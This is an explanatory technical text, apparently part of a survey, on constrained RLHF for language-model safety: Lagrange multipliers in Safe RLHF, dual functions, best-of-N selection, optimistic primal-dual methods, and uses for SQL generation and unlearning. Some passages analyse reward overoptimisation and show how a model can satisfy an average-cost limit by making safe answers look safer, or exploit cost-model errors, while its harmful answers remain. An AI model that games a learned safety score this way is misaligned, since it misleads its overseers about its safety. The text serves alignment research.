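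Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's responses after the third round. In human comparisons, the final model also scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer its answers about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% of the time for harmlessness.

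These gains come from the whole procedure, including the new labels and the attacks, so they do not isolate the effect of the multiplier. In a more direct test, Dai and colleagues trained on the first round's responses with one overall preference per pair. Helpfulness improved considerably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. They also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4.

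### The best policy for a given multiplier

The constrained problem is convex if the model player can choose any distribution over responses, because the expected reward and cost are linear in the probabilities and the KL divergence is convex. If the problem is also strictly feasible, it has no duality gap.

For a fixed multiplier, the best policy has a formula. Define

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}}{Z_\lambda(x)},$$

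where $Z_\lambda(x)$ is the average of $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses and makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r-\lambda c=\beta\ln(\pi_\lambda/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\ln Z_\lambda$. After substituting this into the Lagrangian, any policy $\pi$ earns

$$\beta\ln Z_\lambda(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$$

on prompt $x$, plus the constant $\lambda\tau$. The divergence is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the only best reply. In the earlier patrol problem, every policy tied at the correct multipliers. Here the KL term breaks such ties, so the correct multiplier also identifies the correct policy.

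What remains is a problem with one unknown. The multiplier player minimises the dual function

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x[\ln Z_\lambda(x)]+\lambda\tau.$$

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivatives of the dual function with respect to the multiplier $\lambda$. The slope is the cost limit $\tau$ minus the expected cost under $\pi_\lambda$. The curvature is the variance of the cost for each prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by $\beta$. The curvature is never negative, so raising the multiplier never raises the expected cost, and a binary search can find the multiplier that just meets the limit.

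Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. A detailed answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 3, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. The reference model gives each a probability of one half. Let $\beta=1$ and $\tau=0$.

| Multiplier | Probability of the detailed answer | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.775 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
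| 1 | 12% | 0.24 | −0.52 |

At the solution, the multiplier is about 0.775. The model still gives the harmful answer a quarter of the time, because the refusal's negative cost offsets the harmful answer's positive cost.

A fixed weight of 0.775 would produce the same policy, so in theory the best fixed weight should do as well as Safe RLHF. The advantage that Dai and colleagues measured may come from gaps in their grid of weights, or from how a real network responds to a weight that changes during training. Their algorithm also differs slightly from the problem above because it divides the combined reward and cost by $1+\lambda$ but keeps the weight on the KL term constant. The pull towards the reference model therefore becomes relatively stronger as the multiplier rises.

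### Fixing the multiplier before training

The dual function depends only on the reference model and the two learned scores. A developer can therefore sample responses from the reference model, score them, find the best multiplier and then train the language model once with that weight. Xinmeng Huang and colleagues took this approach in 2024, and Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) call it a one-shot method in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. It trains the model with a fixed penalty whose weight comes from a calculation instead of trial and error. Li and colleagues point out that the calculation assumes the model can reach the ideal distribution $\pi_\lambda$, which a real network may not be able to do.

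The calculation can also need very many samples. With $\beta=0.1$, a response whose net score $r-\lambda c$ is 1 higher than another's gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as much weight. If the reference model produces such responses once in a thousand attempts, they dominate the true average, but a sample of 100 will usually miss them. Chittepu and colleagues prove an error bound for the estimated multiplier that reflects this difficulty. If the scores lie between −1 and 1, $\beta=1$ and the search covers multipliers up to 2, one term of the bound falls to 0.1 only with about 670 billion responses per prompt. This is a worst case, and their experiments worked with far fewer.

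### A limit on how far to raise the reward

Constraints can also protect against errors in the reward model. As training raises the learned reward, people's satisfaction improves at first, then often declines. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls this overoptimisation. Researchers often study it by using a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgments.

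Moskovitz and colleagues treated overoptimisation as a constrained problem in 2023. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. A preliminary run finds the learned reward at which the gold score peaks. The main run then trains the model to stay as close as possible to the reference model while its average reward reaches that target. Here the multiplier weights the reward instead of a cost.

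For a given multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\lambda r}$. This is the ordinary RLHF solution with $\beta=1/\lambda$, so constraining a single reward only automates the choice of $\beta$. Constraints can do more when there are several rewards, as in the original method, because each reward gets its own multiplier. In both cases, the developer must first find the target, and a target found with a gold model is reliable only to the extent that the model's judgments match people's.

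### Applying the multiplier to a finished model

Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and use the multiplier to choose among its responses. They calibrate $\lambda$ on a small set of prompts. For each new prompt, they use best-of-N, generating several responses and returning the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$. The theory for $\pi_\lambda$ describes this procedure only approximately, because it picks the top-ranked response instead of sampling from $\pi_\lambda$.

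They tested it on Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters. Multipliers below the calibrated value violated the limit, and higher ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. They repeated the calibration test on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and found the same pattern. For the smaller Llama model, the calibrated value was 0.6. Best-of-N with this value had the best balance of reward and cost among the tested methods that leave the model unchanged, as scored by the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF, but Safe RLHF did better.

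The result was less clear when GPT-4o-mini judged responses to the same 1,024 prompts. Its ratings for best-of-N hardly changed between multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge not separating helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scores. That is plausible, but the learned scores are not a fully independent check, because the models that selected the responses and the models that graded them learned from similar kinds of safety labels and may share errors.

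*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies constraints each time a model generates a token, which is a word or part of a word. It estimates the final reward and safety score for each candidate token, then reweights the candidates to meet a safety threshold. Solving for the exact multiplier at every token would take too long, so the method uses a quadratic approximation of the dual function around zero. In the two-answer example, such an approximation gives a multiplier of 1.50 instead of 0.775, which cuts the harmful answer's probability to 2% and makes the model more cautious than the limit requires. In tests on safety prompts, the method's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, was 22.3% higher than that of an earlier method for combining several rewards, and it still met the harmlessness threshold.

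### Training a real network

A language model's response probabilities are not concave or convex in its parameters, so the zero-gap result does not carry over exactly. Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, bound the remaining gap by

$$(\beta+B+B\|\lambda\|)\,\nu,$$

where $B$ bounds the scores and $\nu$ measures how closely the network can imitate any policy. The form and the need for strict feasibility are the same as in the earlier bounds for limited networks. With $\beta=0.1$, $B=1$, multipliers that sum to 2 and $\nu=0.01$, the gap is at most 0.031. Nobody knows $\nu$ for a large language model.

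In 2025 Botong Zhang and colleagues proposed a method that alternates between training the model at a fixed multiplier and updating the multiplier. Li and colleagues call it a "multi-shot" method. It keeps the two updates from interfering with each other, but the model must be trained to near the optimum repeatedly, and each run still only approximates the best reply.

Safe RLHF instead takes small steps for both players, which can make them oscillate. Li and colleagues damp the oscillation with optimism, described earlier. They prove that if the policy can be any distribution over responses, the last policy and multiplier converge to the solution, with an error that shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. The proof assumes strict feasibility, bounded rewards and a reference model that gives every response at least some minimum probability. If the policy is a neural network, the theorem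 guarantees only that the last iterate ends up in a neighbourhood of the solution.

The size of that neighbourhood depends on the minimum probability, which must be tiny for long responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, at least one response has a probability of $10^{-450}$ or less. The theorem therefore supports the idea of damping but gives no useful error estimate for a real language model.

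Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a choice between two answers. The constraint limits the probability of the higher-reward answer to at most 0.3, its probability under the reference model. With step sizes of 0.6, the standard method diverges and the optimistic one converges. But the divergence is partly due to the step size. Near the solution, the standard method would also converge with simultaneous steps if the multiplier's step size were below about 0.24, and with alternating steps even at 0.6.

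Li and colleagues' larger experiment trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The optimistic version met the safety limit and scored better than the standard method on both reward and safety. However, they deliberately chose step sizes that made the standard method unstable. The model's learning rate was about five times that of Safe RLHF, and the multiplier's was 12 to 50 times as high. The test therefore shows that the optimistic method can work with large step sizes, but not whether it helps when the standard method is well tuned. Only the multiplier update was optimistic, whereas the theorem covers predictions for both players.

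*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the updates directly from human preferences, without learned rewards. It covers conversations that continue indefinitely, whereas Safe RLHF handled only single exchanges. It proves global convergence, with the number of training steps and human comparisons growing polynomially.

### Constraints on database queries and forgetting

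Chen and colleagues used constraints to train models that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The reward is 1 if a query returns the correct result and 0 otherwise. Each of the five constraints requires at least 95% of responses to meet a condition, such as having the right format or containing a query that runs.

These constraints limit counts, like the rate constraints in fairness training. But a language model samples its responses, so the probability of meeting each condition changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Policy-gradient methods can estimate that change from samples, without a smooth proxy for the count.

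The models trained on 5,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of queries that returned the correct result. SQL-R1 is an earlier method with a hand-designed reward. Chen and colleagues give both its published results and those from their own rerun.

| Model size and benchmark | SQL-R1, rerun | SQL-R1, published | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Spider development set | 79.3 | 78.1 | 82.0 |
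| 3B, Spider test set | 79.7 | 78.9 | 81.3 |
| 3B, BIRD development set | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| 7B, Spider development set | 83.3 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| 7B, Spider test set | 83.2 | 86.1 | 86.7 |
| 7B, BIRD development set | 60.9 | 63.1 | 61.9 |

The constrained models did best in five of the six comparisons, mostly by small margins over the better SQL-R1 figure. The two methods used different rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the multipliers. A fairer test would use the same six measurements with fixed weights.

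Constraints can also help a model forget private or copyrighted text. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, minimise a loss that makes the model's predictions uninformative on the text to be forgotten. The constraint limits the loss on other data to slightly more than its original value, so the original model is strictly feasible. They report that the method matched or beat earlier ones on two standard benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE.

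### Very safe answers can offset harmful ones

An average-cost limit on a language model lets safe responses to some prompts offset harmful responses to others, much as safe episodes can offset dangerous ones in control tasks. Suppose 80% of responses have a cost of −8 and 20% have a cost of 15. The average is −3.4, which satisfies even the stricter limit of −3 from the later rounds of Safe RLHF, although a fifth of the responses are harmful.

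The cost scale makes this worse because it has no lower limit. Lowering a safe answer's cost from −5 to −8 reduces its predicted probability of harm from 0.7% to 0.03%, which hardly matters. But in the average, that reduction offsets a rise in another answer's cost from 0 to 3, which raises its predicted probability of harm from 50% to 95%. The model can therefore meet the constraint on average cost by making its safe answers look even safer, without changing its harmful ones.

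A developer could instead limit the average of $\sigma(c)$, the predicted share of harmful answers. Making a very safe answer even safer would then barely lower the average. Counting negative costs as zero would also prevent the offsetting, but the limit would then have to be positive for strict feasibility to be possible. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* prevents offsetting between prompts by setting a separate constraint for each prompt and token. Chittepu and colleagues also describe their own method, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

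### Errors in the learned cost

The multiplier responds to the cost model's scores even when they are wrong. If the cost model in the two-answer example mistakenly gave the detailed, harmful answer a cost of −1, the average cost would be −1 at every multiplier. The multiplier would fall to zero, and the language model would give the harmful answer 88% of the time while appearing to satisfy the limit.

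In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or unsafe. In the next two rounds, which included prompts from the attacks, its accuracy was 84.5% and 85.9%. Training can amplify such errors because it favours responses that score well, including harmful ones that the cost model mistakes for safe. Human labels are therefore stronger evidence of the final model's safety than its average cost. The labellers found few harmful answers, although the evaluation prompts came from the same kinds of sources as the training prompts.

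*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and proposes a version with a high-confidence guarantee. Such a guarantee can account for having a limited sample of prompts, but not for errors in a learned cost if it relies on one.

As with robots, harm can occur during training, because people read the responses that earlier versions of the model produce. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy used during training to satisfy the harm limits, including the slightly altered policies the algorithm tries to collect feedback. It proves that, with high probability, they all do.

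### Use in deployed models

Published accounts of deployed models offer little evidence that laboratories use this method. Dai and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report and a 2022 Anthropic paper as evidence that both companies included safety-related prompts in RLHF. They cite Meta's Llama 2 paper as an example of balancing reward and cost with weights set by hand. None of these examples shows a laboratory adjusting a multiplier to meet a stated limit. The tests of Safe RLHF, best-of-N selection and optimistic updates all used open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.
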